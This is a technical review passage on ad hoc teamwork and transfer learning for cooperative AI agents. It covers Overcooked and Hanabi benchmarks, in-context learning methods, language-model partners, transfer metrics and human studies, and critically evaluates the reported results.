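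In 100 newly generated kitchens, FCP and E3T scored zero every time, and CEC scored significantly higher than every other method. This is little evidence of how well the methods work with new partners, because FCP and E3T had trained in only one kitchen and couldn't cook in any other, whoever their partner was.

The five standard kitchens provide a better test, because FCP and E3T had trained in them and CEC hadn't. With unfamiliar partners trained by the same method, CEC still scored higher on average than either. Its task was easier than it would have been in a completely new kitchen, because it had trained with the same walls and only the arrangement of the equipment was new. With partners trained by other methods, Jha and colleagues describe CEC as about equal to agents trained with many partners.

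Jha and colleagues also had 80 people play in the two hardest kitchens. CEC scored higher than FCP but lower than E3T. People still rated CEC as less frustrating and more adaptive, and it bumped into them least often. Jha's team suggests that staying out of the way is a general habit that helps in any kitchen, even if it sometimes lowers the score.

Training in random kitchens helps an agent with new partners most likely because it keeps putting the agent in unfamiliar situations. Gessler and colleagues found that such situations cause much of the trouble agents have with new partners.

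If this is right, varied tasks should help less when partners have to agree on one of several equally good plans. A smaller experiment by Jha and colleagues suggests that they do. Two agents on a grid had to stand on two different green squares, and CEC achieved 0.93 of the maximum reward with unfamiliar partners, where a perfect partner would get about 0.96. When the agents could choose a pair of pink squares instead, which made four good plans, CEC dropped to 0.40. The agent trained with many partners got 0.25, so neither method handled the choice well.

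The one attempt to combine the two kinds of variety went badly. When Jha and colleagues added E3T's partly random partners to CEC's random kitchens, the average score in the standard kitchens fell from 131 to 28. The combined agent learned more slowly, reaching only about half of CEC's training reward in the same time. The researchers think it needs a larger network and longer training, so the combination may still work.

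### Keeping several ways to cooperate

Training for average reward tends to produce a policy with one dominant action in each situation. Chan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that this suits ad hoc teamwork poorly, because a soccer player with the ball may need to be ready to shoot or to pass to either of two teammates. Their agent, PADiff, uses a diffusion model, the technique behind many image generators. To train it, they replace actions from recorded games with random ones and teach a network to restore the originals. During play, the agent starts with a random action and refines it in several steps. Different starting points can lead to different results, so the agent can keep several good actions available for the same situation.

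During training, PADiff also has to predict the team's future reward and a future state of the game. This pushes the network to represent where its teammates are heading.

The researchers generated four groups of partners, recorded games with three of them, and tested the agents with the fourth. The table shows PADiff's average score, the best score among eight other agents, and the score of Diffusion-BC, which imitates recorded actions with a plain diffusion model.

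| Task and number of test strategies | PADiff | Best other agent | Diffusion-BC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predator-prey, 4 | 67.0 | 61.2 | 53.8 |
| Predator-prey, 8 | 65.7 | 60.1 | 57.0 |
| Level-Based Foraging, 4 | 0.130 | 0.080 | 0.010 |
| Level-Based Foraging, 8 | 0.117 | 0.065 | 0.010 |
| Overcooked, 4 | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.24 |
| Overcooked, 8 | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.24 |

PADiff came first in every test. Chan and colleagues report an average improvement of 35.25%, but the two largest of the six percentages they averaged (62.5% and 80%) come from foraging, where every agent scored close to zero. In predator-prey, the improvement was about 9%.

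The results also don't show that the improvement came from keeping several ways to cooperate. Diffusion-BC can do that too, and it was among the weakest agents. PADiff got noticeably worse without either of its two predictions, so anticipating the teammates probably contributed more. In theory, an agent that knows its partner and can see the whole game needs only one good action in each situation. Having several is useful when the agent can tell from its partner's behaviour which one to take. Choosing at random would often mean passing to the wrong player.

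### The training partners are a coverage assumption

A single network depends on its past partners as much as a library does, because training maximises its average score with those partners only. If scores lie between 0 and R, and d is the share of future encounters that would have to change for the mix of partners to match the one in training, then the average score with future partners is at least the training average minus d · R. When every future partner is new, d is 1 and the formula guarantees nothing. Any success the agent has with new partners comes from their resemblance to its training partners, which the formula doesn't measure.

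*Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) describes a kitchen where people could cook with tomatoes, but the training partners generated by CoMeDi never did. The agent trained with those partners did poorly with people. The paper's own method, GAMMA, learns a model of the existing partners and uses it to generate more. This helped somewhat, but the new partners didn't use tomatoes either, and the agent still did poorly. When GAMMA was applied to a better population from another method, it scored 88, compared with 64 for an agent trained on that population directly. Generating more partners can fill gaps between existing ones, but it can't be relied on to supply a strategy that all of them lack.

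Strouse and colleagues found that 32 self-play agents were enough for their kitchens, but warn that more complicated games may need an unrealistically large number. A larger population also gives each partner less weight in training. With 96 equally likely partners, one that needs an unusual response contributes about 1% of the average, so training may produce a policy that does badly with that partner in exchange for a small gain with the others.

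A library is easier to extend than a single network when a gap is found, because the designer can add an entry without changing the rest. A single network needs more training, which can make it worse at tasks it already handles. When Jha and colleagues trained copies of CEC for another 100 million steps, each in one standard kitchen, the copies got better in those kitchens and worse in the 100 new ones. OTLPP retrains a copy of a stored policy, so the original is unchanged.

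## Adapting from the interaction history without retraining

OTLPP trained for up to 100,000 games to adjust a copied policy to one new teammate. A faster option, called in-context reinforcement learning, is to keep the network's weights fixed and change only its input. The agent records its observations, actions and rewards with its current partner. At every step, it feeds this record to a sequence model, which outputs the next action. The model is usually a transformer, the kind of network used in language models. If this works, the same weights produce different behaviour with different partners, and the agent plays better as the record grows.

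The recurrent agents in the previous section also adapt without changing their weights, but mostly within a single game. An in-context agent keeps its interaction history from one game to the next, so in principle it could still be learning about its partner in the fiftieth game.

### What the model learns to predict

Algorithm Distillation (AD), a method from 2023, trains the model on learning histories. Each history follows one reinforcement learner from its first random moves to competent play with one partner. The model has to predict every action the learner took, given everything that happened before it:

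L_AD(θ) = −Σ_t log π_θ(a_t | h_t)

Here a_t is the learner's action at step t, h_t is the record up to that point, including earlier episodes, and π_θ(a_t | h_t) is the probability that a model with weights θ assigns to that action. Training minimizes L_AD. Knowing what the learner has tried and what rewards it received helps predict its next action, because learners repeat what worked. A model that predicts these actions accurately should therefore also improve when it plays by itself, because it would be imitating the process of learning.

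The Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT), also from 2023, skips the learning process. The model receives the current observation o and a set C of earlier steps with the same partner, in any order. It has to predict a*, the action that a fully trained agent would take:

L_DPT(θ) = −log π_θ(a* | o, C)

This amounts to a belief over partners without an explicit library. Suppose the steps in C imply a 90% chance that the soup-making partner is an onion carrier and a 10% chance that it is a plate carrier. An expert would fetch a plate with the onion carrier and an onion with the plate carrier, so the model minimizes its loss by giving the plate a probability of 0.9. DPT also shares AATEAM's weakness under uncertainty. When the two partners are equally likely, it will fetch a plate half the time and an onion half the time instead of doing every job itself.

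### The ICRL4AHT benchmark

Both methods had worked well in single-agent tasks. Jing and colleagues built a benchmark called ICRL4AHT to test whether these methods also work with unfamiliar partners. It uses OvercookedV2, where each chef sees only the 5-by-5 area around itself and the recipe changes after every correct delivery. The chefs earn 20 points for a correct dish and lose 20 for a wrong one. In some kitchens, they have to press a button to see the recipe and lose 5 points for doing so.

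The training data came from 80 learned partners, which the researchers generated with FCP, CoMeDi and two versions of BRDiv. For each partner, they trained a new agent from scratch for 60 million steps, in 1,024 copies of the kitchen at once, and recorded the first 100 steps of every episode. They kept only the data from the 128 copies with the best combination of high final scores and large improvements, which reduced the total from about 1.2 billion steps to 150 million.

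The test partners were hand-written programs from four families, with five versions of each:

- Recipe-aware partners follow the recipe but contribute little by themselves.
- Territory partners stay in their part of the kitchen, and the designer can set them to block passages, hoard items or barely move.
- Assembly-line partners typically specialise, for example in fetching ingredients or in plating and delivering.
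- Greedy partners do whatever seems most useful at the moment and need almost no help.

Each version played 100 episodes with the agent. The table shows the average score per episode and includes, for comparison, an agent that acts at random.

| Test | AD | DPT | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| New partners, average of six familiar kitchens | 8.1 | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| Four of these kitchens | 12.8 | 12.8 | 11.0 |
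| Demo Wide | 5.5 | 9.1 | 0.2 |
| Test Wide | −7.9 | −15.9 | 0.0 |
| New partners, average of two new kitchens | 2.6 | 6.9 | 8.0 |

(These figures come from the paper's tables. Its main text gives different averages for the familiar kitchens, which appear to be single-kitchen results under the wrong names.)

Neither method improved much with practice. Jing and colleagues measured the gain in average score from each agent's first 20 episodes to its last 20, and it was small for both methods in both familiar and new kitchens.

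### How much the scores reveal

In the four kitchens grouped in the table, AD and DPT had almost identical scores with every family of partners: 40 with greedy partners, 10 to 12 with assembly-line partners, and 0 with the other two families. Random play scored 35 to 40 with greedy partners. The partner probably made the soups, and the agent hardly affected the result. If so, an agent that stood still would have scored about the same, and these scores tell us little about adaptation.

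The tables also don't include best-response scores. With a partner that hoards plates or blocks the only passage, a score of 0 might be close to the best possible. Such a partner may not be competent by Stone and colleagues' definition.

Test Wide is much better evidence. With recipe-aware partners, AD scored −18.0 and DPT −23.4, so the agents or their partners must have delivered wrong soups. Random play scored 0, probably because it never delivered anything. Penalties can accumulate quickly because the recipe changes only after a correct delivery. Suppose two recipes are equally likely, and an agent always makes the same soup and delivers two per episode. If the first delivery is wrong, the second is too, for a total of −40. If the first is right, the team gains 20 points and is equally likely to gain or lose 20 on the second, for an average total of 20. The average across both cases is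 −10.

Both models receive the rewards as part of their input. An agent that loses about 20 points per episode could do better by no longer delivering soup, and it could work that out without understanding its partner. Neither model made this correction in 100 episodes.

The failure in new kitchens is less surprising, because each model had trained in only one kitchen and had no examples of how kitchens can differ. Each then played in a variant of that kitchen, with the recipe visible from one side only or with the pot and the serving counter swapped. In the swapped kitchen, random play scored 17.9 with greedy partners, while AD scored 3.3 and DPT 2.3, so the trained agents were apparently hindering their partners. FCP had a similar problem in Jha and colleagues' tests.

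### Attempts to fix the result

Jing and colleagues tried several changes, none of which produced clear improvement during play.

The first was a longer record. By default, the record covered 500 steps, or five of the 146 episodes in a learning history. A learner improves very little in five episodes, so AD might have had little learning to imitate. The researchers tested records of up to 10,000 steps, or 100 episodes. In Test Wide, as the record grew from 500 to 2,000 steps, DPT's score rose from −15.9 to −8.7, while AD's stayed between −7.6 and −8.8. Even longer records brought only modest further gains, so both methods still did worse than random play there.

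Adding the partner's most recent action to the models' input raised AD's average score from 8.1 to 9.0 in familiar kitchens but lowered it from 2.6 to −0.5 in new ones. Networks with up to three times as many layers and five times as many training steps scored slightly higher, but their curves were still flat. A version of AD with a recurrent memory instead of a transformer did about as well as the original.

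The researchers also trained a model, based on an architecture called AMAGO, to maximise reward rather than imitate actions. It averaged 8.3 in familiar kitchens and 3.4 in new ones, close to AD's scores. It was trained on the same recorded data, so the experiment does not rule out the data as the problem.

The training data may be partly responsible. The original learner updated its policy with experience from all 1,024 copies of the kitchen, but each history contains only one copy, so it leaves out most of what the learner learned from. The same learner also played in every copy, so differences between copies were largely luck, and the selection favoured copies with an unlucky start and a lucky finish. A model trained on such histories may learn that scores tend to rise over time without learning how earlier results should change its actions. This would explain AD's failure better than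 DPT's, because DPT does not imitate the learner's progress. Jing and colleagues did not test this explanation.

### The shift from learned to hand-written partners

The test partners were deliberately unlike the training partners. On average, the learned partners chose a different action from the hand-written ones in more than half the situations. This makes the test hard, so an agent could fail it even if it adapts well to more familiar partners.

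The paper's appendix therefore reports an easier test, in which AD and DPT played in familiar kitchens with learned partners they had not trained with. They did moderately better than with the hand-written partners, but still did not improve strongly from one episode to the next. The change of partner type thus explains some of the low scores but not the lack of adaptation, which persisted even with partners from the same source as the training partners.

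*CooT*, by contrast, reports effective coordination with unseen partners after a few episodes. Much like DPT, its transformer reads complete interaction histories and predicts the actions that best complement the partner's behaviour. ICRL4AHT did not test CooT, so the two results do not directly contradict each other, but they suggest that the outcome depends on the training data and the choice of partners. A fair comparison would run CooT on the ICRL4AHT benchmark.

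Wang and Shi (2025), in *Sequence Modeling for N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork*, also had success with a transformer, on a related problem in which the designer controls several members of a team instead of one. Their model takes as input the past observations and actions of all the controlled agents together. On a task in the strategy game StarCraft II, it learned from less experience than an earlier method, POAM, and did better with unseen teammates. This is evidence that a transformer can produce a good policy for unfamiliar teams, but it doesn't show that the transformer learns during play.

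### Language models with a library of examples

AD and DPT learn only from past partners in one game. A language model is trained on a vast amount of text, including text about cooking and teamwork, so it might make sensible predictions about a new teammate without training with any past ones. In transfer learning terms, the source would be its general knowledge.

*Leveraging Large Language Model for Heterogeneous Ad Hoc Teamwork Collaboration* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes an early attempt. A robot joins an unknown team of robots that is tidying a house, and it needs no training to do so. A language model proposes and ranks several possible jobs for the robot, then goes down the list and rejects any that are infeasible given the teammates' messages. Those messages include each teammate's location, abilities and current job, so the robot has to infer much less than most agents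 in this field.

*ReCollab* uses a language model, GPT-5, to assign an Overcooked partner to a known type after 20 steps. The researchers created five types of partner by giving extra rewards for different jobs. The agent summarises in words what it saw in the first 20 steps, such as how long the partner stood near the plates. The prompt contains this summary, a description of how each type usually behaves, and the five most similar examples from a collection of 50 labelled episodes.

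The table shows how often each method named the right type, followed by its average score.

| Method | Cramped Room | Asymmetric Advantage | Coordination Ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ReCollab* | 92%, 121 | 77%, 182 | 96%, 146 |
| GPT-5 without the examples | 66%, 103 | 39%, 150 | 35%, 66 |
| PLASTIC | 81%, 119 | 69%, 201 | 58%, 134 |
| Logistic regression | 96%, 130 | 69%, 201 | 81%, 140 |
| One default policy throughout | –, 46 | –, 190 | –, 44 |
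| Agent that is told the type | –, 188 | –, 272 | –, 188 |

Guessing would be right 20% of the time. Without the retrieved examples, GPT-5 did only moderately better than that in two of the kitchens, even though the prompt described every type. Most of the improvement over guessing came from the examples, so the method still depended mainly on a library of past teammates.

Logistic regression, a simple statistical method, did about as well as *ReCollab* when given the same summary features. It scored higher in two kitchens and 6 points lower in the third, a difference far smaller than the variation between runs. This makes it hard to argue that a large language model was necessary.

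Recognising the partner more often did not always lead to a higher score. In Asymmetric Advantage, *ReCollab* named the right type most often but scored lower than both PLASTIC and an agent that always played the default policy. Some mistakes reduced the score more than others, as in the kitchen with two counters. Every test partner belonged to one of the five stored types, so the experiment did not test adaptation to new types.

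### Language models that talk to their partner

Two language models can also discuss what to do. *The Collaboration Gap* tested how well 32 models do this when they have agreed on nothing in advance. Two models each receive a map of the same 6-by-6 maze, but with different cells hidden, so neither can reliably plan a route alone. They have up to 50 messages to find a route, and both must agree to every move. They get no instructions on how to describe positions or divide the work.

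The score is the fraction of the shortest route that the pair has covered. If the shortest route takes eight steps and the pair stops two steps short of the goal, it scores (8 − 2) / 8 = 0.75. For comparison, each model also solved mazes alone, once with the complete map and once with both partial maps.

About half of the models solved nearly every maze alone when given the complete map. Almost all the models did clearly worse when paired with a copy of themselves than they had alone, and the drop was particularly large for small models trained to imitate larger ones. When o3, a strong model, was paired with the weaker GPT-4.1 mini, the results also depended on which model spoke first.

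| First speaker | Second speaker | Score |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | o3 | 0.88 |
| o3 | GPT-4.1 mini | 0.77 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | o3 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 mini | 0.39 |

In the researchers' examples, o3 opened by defining a coordinate system, stating where the pair was and asking for the missing cells. GPT-4.1 mini explained the map's symbols but not how to refer to positions. This omission can make the pair fail, because (1, 2) and (2, 1) are different cells and a partner may read the row and column in the opposite order. When GPT-4.1 mini spoke first, o3 adapted to it by partly copying its worse style and planning one small step at a time.

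The researchers checked this explanation on a larger sample of 53 pairings. Pairs that did more to establish a shared understanding, for example by exchanging their maps, tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.69. Pairs that planned more than three moves ahead had an average score of 0.75, compared with 0.47 for the others. The correlation alone does not prove that the shared understanding caused the higher scores, because language models did the labelling and stronger models are better at both establishing a shared understanding and scoring well.

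For more direct evidence, the researchers had o3 write the opening message and then replaced it with the weaker model for the rest of the conversation. This one message raised the score substantially, although o3 had seen only half the maze and could not have given away the route. o3 helped less the later it joined the two weak models' conversation.

A model's score with one partner was also a poor predictor of its score with another. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.48 with a copy of itself, but 0.86 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.90 with Grok 3 mini when the other model spoke first. Its score with itself was low partly because the two copies sometimes explored separately, which the grading software could not handle.

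The instructions may have widened the gap by telling the models that the game was timed and that they should hurry, which would discourage a careful opening message. The gap also isn't a fixed limit of language models, since GPT-5, the best of the 2025 models tested, had almost none. It scored 0.99 with its own copy and lost little on mazes of up to 10 by 10.

Each maze was a separate conversation, so the experiment measured how well two models reach an understanding from scratch. It did not test whether they cooperate better in their tenth maze together than in their first.

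### Carrying knowledge of a partner to a new task

The methods so far start over when the task changes, even if the partner stays the same. *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* describes an agent, CE-CM, that keeps what it has learned about a partner's abilities. It uses a planner and a simulation of the task instead of a language model.

The agent describes its partner as a list of yes-or-no abilities, such as being able to pick things up in the bedroom. After each task, it draws 500 random lists and simulates how the team would have acted if each list were true. It keeps the lists whose simulated events are close enough to what happened. If it keeps 40 lists and 36 of them include picking things up in the bedroom, it gives that ability a probability of 0.9. It plans the next task as if the partner has every ability whose probability is above 0.5,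 then adds the evidence from that task.

The researchers first tried this in a simulated household with 20 abilities. After five tasks, the agent's estimates were almost entirely correct for both partners. At first the partner had to correct about 75% of the agent's actions. By the end, a partner with few abilities corrected fewer than 5%, and one with many corrected fewer than 30%.

In a version of Overcooked with ten abilities, the estimates improved too, but for two of the three partners the number of corrections hardly changed. The household task has one clearly best way to divide the work once the agent knows who can do what, but in Overcooked several plans are equally good, so the partner's habits matter too. The estimates still helped the agent avoid plans that relied on things the partner could not do.

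People's abilities were harder to infer. Fifteen participants played 15 episodes each, and the game disabled some of their actions to imitate missing abilities. CE-CM rejected nearly every list because people rarely did exactly what its planner would have done. A second version, CE-CM-Div, runs up to 50 different simulations for each list and keeps the list if any simulation is close to what happened.

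| Actions disabled | Error of CE-CM | Error of CE-CM-Div |
|---|---|---|
| Handling vegetables | 0.49 | 0.29 |
| Cutting and delivering | 0.75 | 0.39 |
| Handling plates and delivering | 0.46 | 0.27 |

CE-CM-Div was much better than CE-CM, but CE-CM is a weak baseline. The errors appear to be the share of the ten abilities that the agent got wrong. In the first and third rows, the participants lacked three of the ten, so an agent that assumed they could do everything would have had an error of 0.30, almost the same as CE-CM-Div.

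The method also assumes that the partner knows what both it and the agent can do, and overrules the agent whenever the agent's plan does not fit. The agent therefore learns from tasks in which the partner has already corrected the coordination, which many teammates in ad hoc teamwork could not do. With people, the researchers only estimated abilities from recorded games. The agent did not use these estimates in play, so the study did not test whether they would have made it a better partner.

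## When transfer helps and when it misleads

Whether transfer has helped depends on which measure researchers choose and what they compare the result with.

### Measures of transfer

Taylor and Stone (2009), in *Transfer Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains*, describe the usual measures:

- Jumpstart is the gain in score at the very start, before the agent has learned anything from the new task.
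- Final performance, or asymptotic performance, is the score the agent eventually settles at.
- Time to threshold is how long the agent needs to reach a score chosen in advance.
- Total reward is everything the agent earns over the whole period.

These can disagree. Suppose an agent learning from scratch scores 1 in its first game with a new partner, 2 in the second, and so on up to 100, where it stays. Another agent plays a stored policy that scores 70 every time.

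| Measure | Learning from scratch | Stored policy |
|---|---|---|
| Score in the first game | 1 | 70 |
| Final score | 100 | 70 |
| First game with a score of at least 50 | 50th | 1st |
| First game with a score of at least 90 | 90th | never |
| Total over 100 games | 5,050 | 7,000 |
| Total over 1,000 games | 95,050 | 70,000 |

The stored policy has the higher total reward until game 165, so a robot should probably use it if it joins a team for an afternoon, and learn instead if it stays for a year.

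Taylor and Stone also define a transfer ratio, which is the extra total reward from transfer divided by the total without it. If the total is 1,000 with transfer and 500 without, the ratio is 1. If a fixed bonus added 500 to both totals, the ratio would fall to 0.5 even though neither agent played differently. *Transfer Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses the same name for the ratio of the final performances.

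Researchers also choose whether to count the time spent on the source tasks. *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2020) calls it "weak transfer" when they treat that time as already spent, and "strong transfer" when they include it. Ignoring that time is reasonable for an ad hoc agent that will use its library with many future partners, but misleading if the agent built the library for a single partner.

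In real tests, too, the comparison between two methods can change after the first game. *CooT* compares its transformer with GAMMA, the method that generates extra training partners. In the Overcooked kitchen Coordination Ring, both scored about 30 in the first game with a new partner, but CooT averaged 41.1 over the first ten. In Counter Circuit, CooT scored 21.3 in the first game, against 9.6 for GAMMA, and averaged 22.7 over the first ten. CooT's advantage in Counter Circuit therefore came almost entirely from a better starting policy rather than from adapting to the partner.

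### The choice of baseline

Comparing a transferred agent with one that starts from scratch tests whether past experience helps. In a game like Overcooked it nearly always does, because the agent that starts from scratch still has to learn how to make soup. Comparing the transferred agent with the best stored policy tests whether adaptation improves on the library, and comparing it with a single general policy tests whether telling partners apart is worth the effort.

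*CooT* includes the last two comparisons. The general policy is a recurrent network trained with a varied population of partners, using a method called HSP. *CooT* also tests a version of this policy that keeps training during its 50 episodes with each new partner.

| Agent | Coordination Ring | Average of five kitchens |
|---|---|---|
| PLASTIC, selecting a stored policy | 19.4 | not tested |
| One general policy | 41.1 | 56.2 |
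| The general policy with further training | 41.3 | 56.3 |
| CooT | 38.3 | 68.8 |

In Coordination Ring, CooT scored almost twice as much as PLASTIC but slightly less than the general policy, though this second gap is small compared with the variation between training runs. With two other sets of test partners, CooT scored about the same as the general policy with one and higher with the other.

CooT clearly beats the general policy on average over five kitchens, but about three quarters of its lead comes from one kitchen, Bothway Coordination, where CooT scored 101.9 and the general policy 55.0. A simple network that imitated the same expert players, with no memory of its partner, scored 99.0 there, so most of the lead in that kitchen can't be due to adapting to the partner.

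Training with better partners can also make a general policy a stronger baseline. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* compares its agent, TALENTS, with a general policy in a more complicated version of Overcooked. When both used 24 partners from Fictitious Co-Play, TALENTS scored 596 in the Ring kitchen and the general policy scored 289. When both used 24 partners with deliberately different preferences, TALENTS scored 648 and the general policy scored 640, so adapting to the partner brought almost no gain in that kitchen. This second population was more like the test partners, who also had different preferences.

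### Scores relative to what each partner allows

A raw score also depends on the partner. In *CooT*'s Coordination Ring tests, the best response earned 140 with one partner, 40 with another, and 0 with a third. A score of 40 is therefore perfect with the second partner but less than a third of what was possible with the first.

Suppose one agent scores 120 with the 140-point partner and 10 with the 40-point partner, and another scores 90 and 38. Their average scores are nearly equal, at 65 and 64, but as fractions of the best response, the averages are 0.55 and 0.80. In the raw average, the first agent's high score with the easier partner offsets its failure with the other one.

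Dividing by a partner's best-response score is impossible when that score is 0, so *CooT* leaves such partners out. It also magnifies the effect of luck with weak partners, since one soup is worth 20 points, half of what is available with the 40-point partner. And the estimated best score can be too low. When agents in the *JaxAHT* benchmark beat a partner's estimate, the researchers had to raise it to the highest score they had seen.

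### Negative transfer in a one-step game

A small game shows how transfer can mislead an agent. In each step, the agent chooses action A or B, receives a reward, and starts again. With its old partner, the reward was 1 for A and 0 for B, and the agent has stored these values. With the new partner, the rewards are reversed.

Compare this agent with one that starts from scratch, with both values at 0. Both usually take the action with the higher value and break ties at random, but in 5% of steps they pick one of the two actions at random. After each step, they move the value of the chosen action a tenth of the way towards the reward:

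new value = 0.9 × old value + 0.1 × reward

The learner that starts from scratch takes 2 steps on average to try B. If it tries A first, it gets no reward, both values stay at 0, and it again has an even chance of trying B. As soon as it tries B, the value of B rises to 0.1 and B becomes its usual choice.

The transferred learner keeps choosing A. Each failure lowers A's value by a tenth, to 0.9, 0.81 and so on, but the value never reaches 0, so A always looks better than an untried B. The learner tries B only when it explores and happens to pick it, which has a probability of 0.05 × ½ = 0.025 on each step, so it takes 40 steps on average to try B.

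One success with B may not be enough either. It raises B's value to 0.1, but A's value after n failures is 0.9ⁿ, which doesn't fall below 0.1 until n = 22. If the agent finds B after five steps, it will therefore go back to A. On average, the agent takes about 45 steps to switch to B for good. Over the first 100 steps, it earns about 58 points, compared with about 97 for the learner from scratch.

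Now suppose that A still gives a reward of 1 with the new partner and B still gives 0. The transferred learner chooses A in 97.5% of steps from the beginning, whereas the learner from scratch chooses it half the time until it finds out that A gives the reward. This is a large jumpstart, but it adds only about 1 point over 100 steps because the learner from scratch catches up quickly. Transfer would raise the average score here only if fewer than about one in 40 new partners reversed the rewards.

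Transfer helps more when the right action is harder to find. With 50 actions, only one of which is rewarded, a learner starting from scratch needs 50 steps on average to find it. Correct stored values save nearly all of these steps. But if the stored values favour a wrong action, the agent needs 1,000 steps, so even here the stored values must be right for about 19 out of 20 partners for transfer to save steps on average.

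Transfer can mislead an agent even when two tasks look almost identical. In an example by Taylor and Stone, an agent walks along a corridor to a junction and turns north or south. The reward is in the northern room in the source task and in the southern room in the target task. The best policies for the two tasks differ only at the junction, but an agent that copies the old policy goes north and gets no reward.

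### The Hanabi few-shot study

Nekoei, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Few-shot Coordination*, measured how long trained agents take to adapt to unfamiliar partners in two-player Hanabi. They selected one learner from each of five training methods:

- In independent Q-learning (IQL), the simplest method, each player learns the values of its own actions and treats the other player as part of the environment.
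- VDN learns a value for the two players' actions together, as the sum of one value for each player.
- IQL with other-play and VDN with other-play add a technique that discourages arbitrary conventions by making agents treat symmetrical strategies alike.
- Off-Belief Learning (OBL) trains each player as if all earlier moves had come from a fixed random policy. This keeps players from reading private meanings into each other's hints.

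Other-play and OBL are designed for zero-shot coordination, and OBL was among the best methods for it at the time.

The researchers paired each learner with five partners whose policies stayed fixed, and repeated this with three sets of partners. All the partners could score highly with someone, but the sets differed in how badly their members played with one another. Each learner kept training during the test, and the researchers averaged its results with each partner over 1,000 independent runs. They measured adaptation regret, the points lost over T games compared with an upper limit C*:

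regret = T · C* − (total score over the T games)

If a learner scores 10 in each of its first 1,000 games and 20 in each of the next 1,000, its regret is 20,000 when C* is set to 25, the maximum score in Hanabi. If even the best response to that partner scores only 20, then 10,000 of those points were never available. Nekoei and colleagues set C* to 25 for every partner in their main results. They found that instead using the score each partner gets when playing with a copy of itself hardly changed the average regret per game.

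OBL agents played well with other OBL agents but poorly with partners trained by IQL or VDN. The methods needed millions of games to adapt to differently trained partners, and even with careful tuning they all needed at least thousands to adapt well. At one minute per game, a million games would take almost two years of continuous play.

IQL often adapted as fast as OBL. With the most diverse partners, both started at about the same score. IQL was ahead after 20,000 games, but OBL had overtaken it by 200,000. With the other two sets of partners, OBL also scored lower than the other methods after 20,000 games, but it had started from a much lower score, so it didn't necessarily learn more slowly. IQL and VDN both did better without other-play. A technique that helps agents coordinate immediately with similar agents may therefore do little to help them adapt to different ones.

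The comparison gives some agents an advantage. All the learners used IQL's learning rule during the test, which may have suited the agent that had trained with it. The partners also included an OBL agent, which probably raised OBL's final score.

Some of the slowness also comes from the training set-up. The original settings run 80 × 80 = 6,400 games at once, so the agent starts thousands of games before it can learn from the first. Adaptation improved when the researchers ran fewer games in parallel and updated the network more often per game, but with too few parallel games, the stored experience became less varied and adaptation got worse again.

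Every learner in the study was already trained, so the results show that adaptation was slow but not whether earlier training sped it up or slowed it down.

### Tests with people

In the *CooT* study, 36 people played Overcooked in Coordination Ring. Each played eight rounds in a row with each of four agents.

| Agent | Average score | Chosen as best partner |
|---|---|---|
| CooT | 63.5 | 18 people |
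| General policy (MEP) | 53.0 | 8 people |
| Imitation without memory | 51.0 | 5 people |
| General policy (HSP) | 40.5 | 5 people |

MEP and HSP are both general policies, but they trained with different populations. In this same kitchen, HSP had the highest average of the four with artificial partners and the lowest with people, so a ranking based on artificial partners may be wrong for human ones.

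Participants rated CooT slightly higher than MEP for adaptivity (3.1 compared with 2.9) and clearly higher for collaboration. Nine of them explicitly described CooT as adapting, compared with three to five for each of the other agents. But people also learn over eight rounds, so the averages don't show how much of the improvement in teamwork came from the agent adapting to the person and how much from the person adapting to the agent.

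TALENTS had a larger test, with 119 people and three kitchens. Each person played one four-minute round with TALENTS, one with GAMMA and one with a general policy, so TALENTS had only four minutes to adapt to each person. Teams with TALENTS scored significantly higher than teams with either other agent. The researchers slowed all the agents down to roughly human speed, so faster reactions can't explain the difference.

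### Conditions for useful transfer

The best-supported condition is that the old and new partners require similar responses. Researchers tested this directly in the foraging experiments with GPAT, which did much better when its stored skills suited the new teammate. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* uses a measure that captures this kind of similarity. It takes two pairs of agents, A and B, that each trained together, and exchanges their members:

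s(A, B) = (score of the two mixed pairs) / (score of the two original pairs)

Suppose that in pair A the first chef carries onions and the second carries plates, and that in pair B the jobs are reversed. If the pairs swap partners, one new team carries only onions and the other only plates, so s = 0. If the pairs differ only in their routes to the pot, the mixed teams may score as much as the original ones, in which case s = 1. The agent in that study, TBS, groups its training partners by this measure, trains one policy per group, and selects among the policies during play. Removing the grouping lowered its scores.

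The amount of data from the new partner matters too, but experiments have tested only parts of the range. In the pursuit task, 1,000 observed steps gave a more useful teammate model than 100, but retraining a whole policy takes far more data. *CooT* trained a general policy for 50 more episodes with each of nine new partners and averaged the scores.

| Learning rate | Average score |
|---|---|
| 0.00000001 | 29.4 |
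| 0.0000001 | 29.9 |
| 0.000001 | 28.3 |
| 0.00001 | 22.1 |

At the lowest rate the network barely changes, so 29.4 is probably close to its score without further training. So fifty episodes of retraining did almost nothing at low rates and made the agent worse at the highest. Even OTLPP's much longer retraining gained only a little on average. There may be a range where the agent has enough data to improve on a stored policy but too little to learn a good one from scratch, but this remains a conjecture.

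Experience with more past partners helps, at least in Overcooked. In Coordination Ring, CooT scored 38.3 with 36 training partners and 29.1 with 12. In Counter Circuit, both TBS and a general policy improved as training partners increased from 5 to 75, and TBS improved more. But these results don't show that an agent should combine several sources for one new partner. In the pursuit test of that idea, five sources were not clearly better than one.

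A small signalling game in the TBS study suggests why selection gains more from a larger population. One player sees a number from 1 to 4 and sends one of four signals. The other guesses the number, scoring 1 point if right and −1 if wrong, or passes and scores 0. The number is then revealed. The pair plays 16 rounds, and there are 24 ways to assign a different signal to each number. TBS and a single general policy did about equally well with few training partners, but TBS did better with many.

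A single policy with memory could in principle earn about 13 of the 16 possible points with any consistent partner. It would pass the first time it sees each of three signals, learn their meanings, and infer the fourth. The general policy apparently failed to learn this approach, so its weakness came from training rather than from a limit on what one policy can do.

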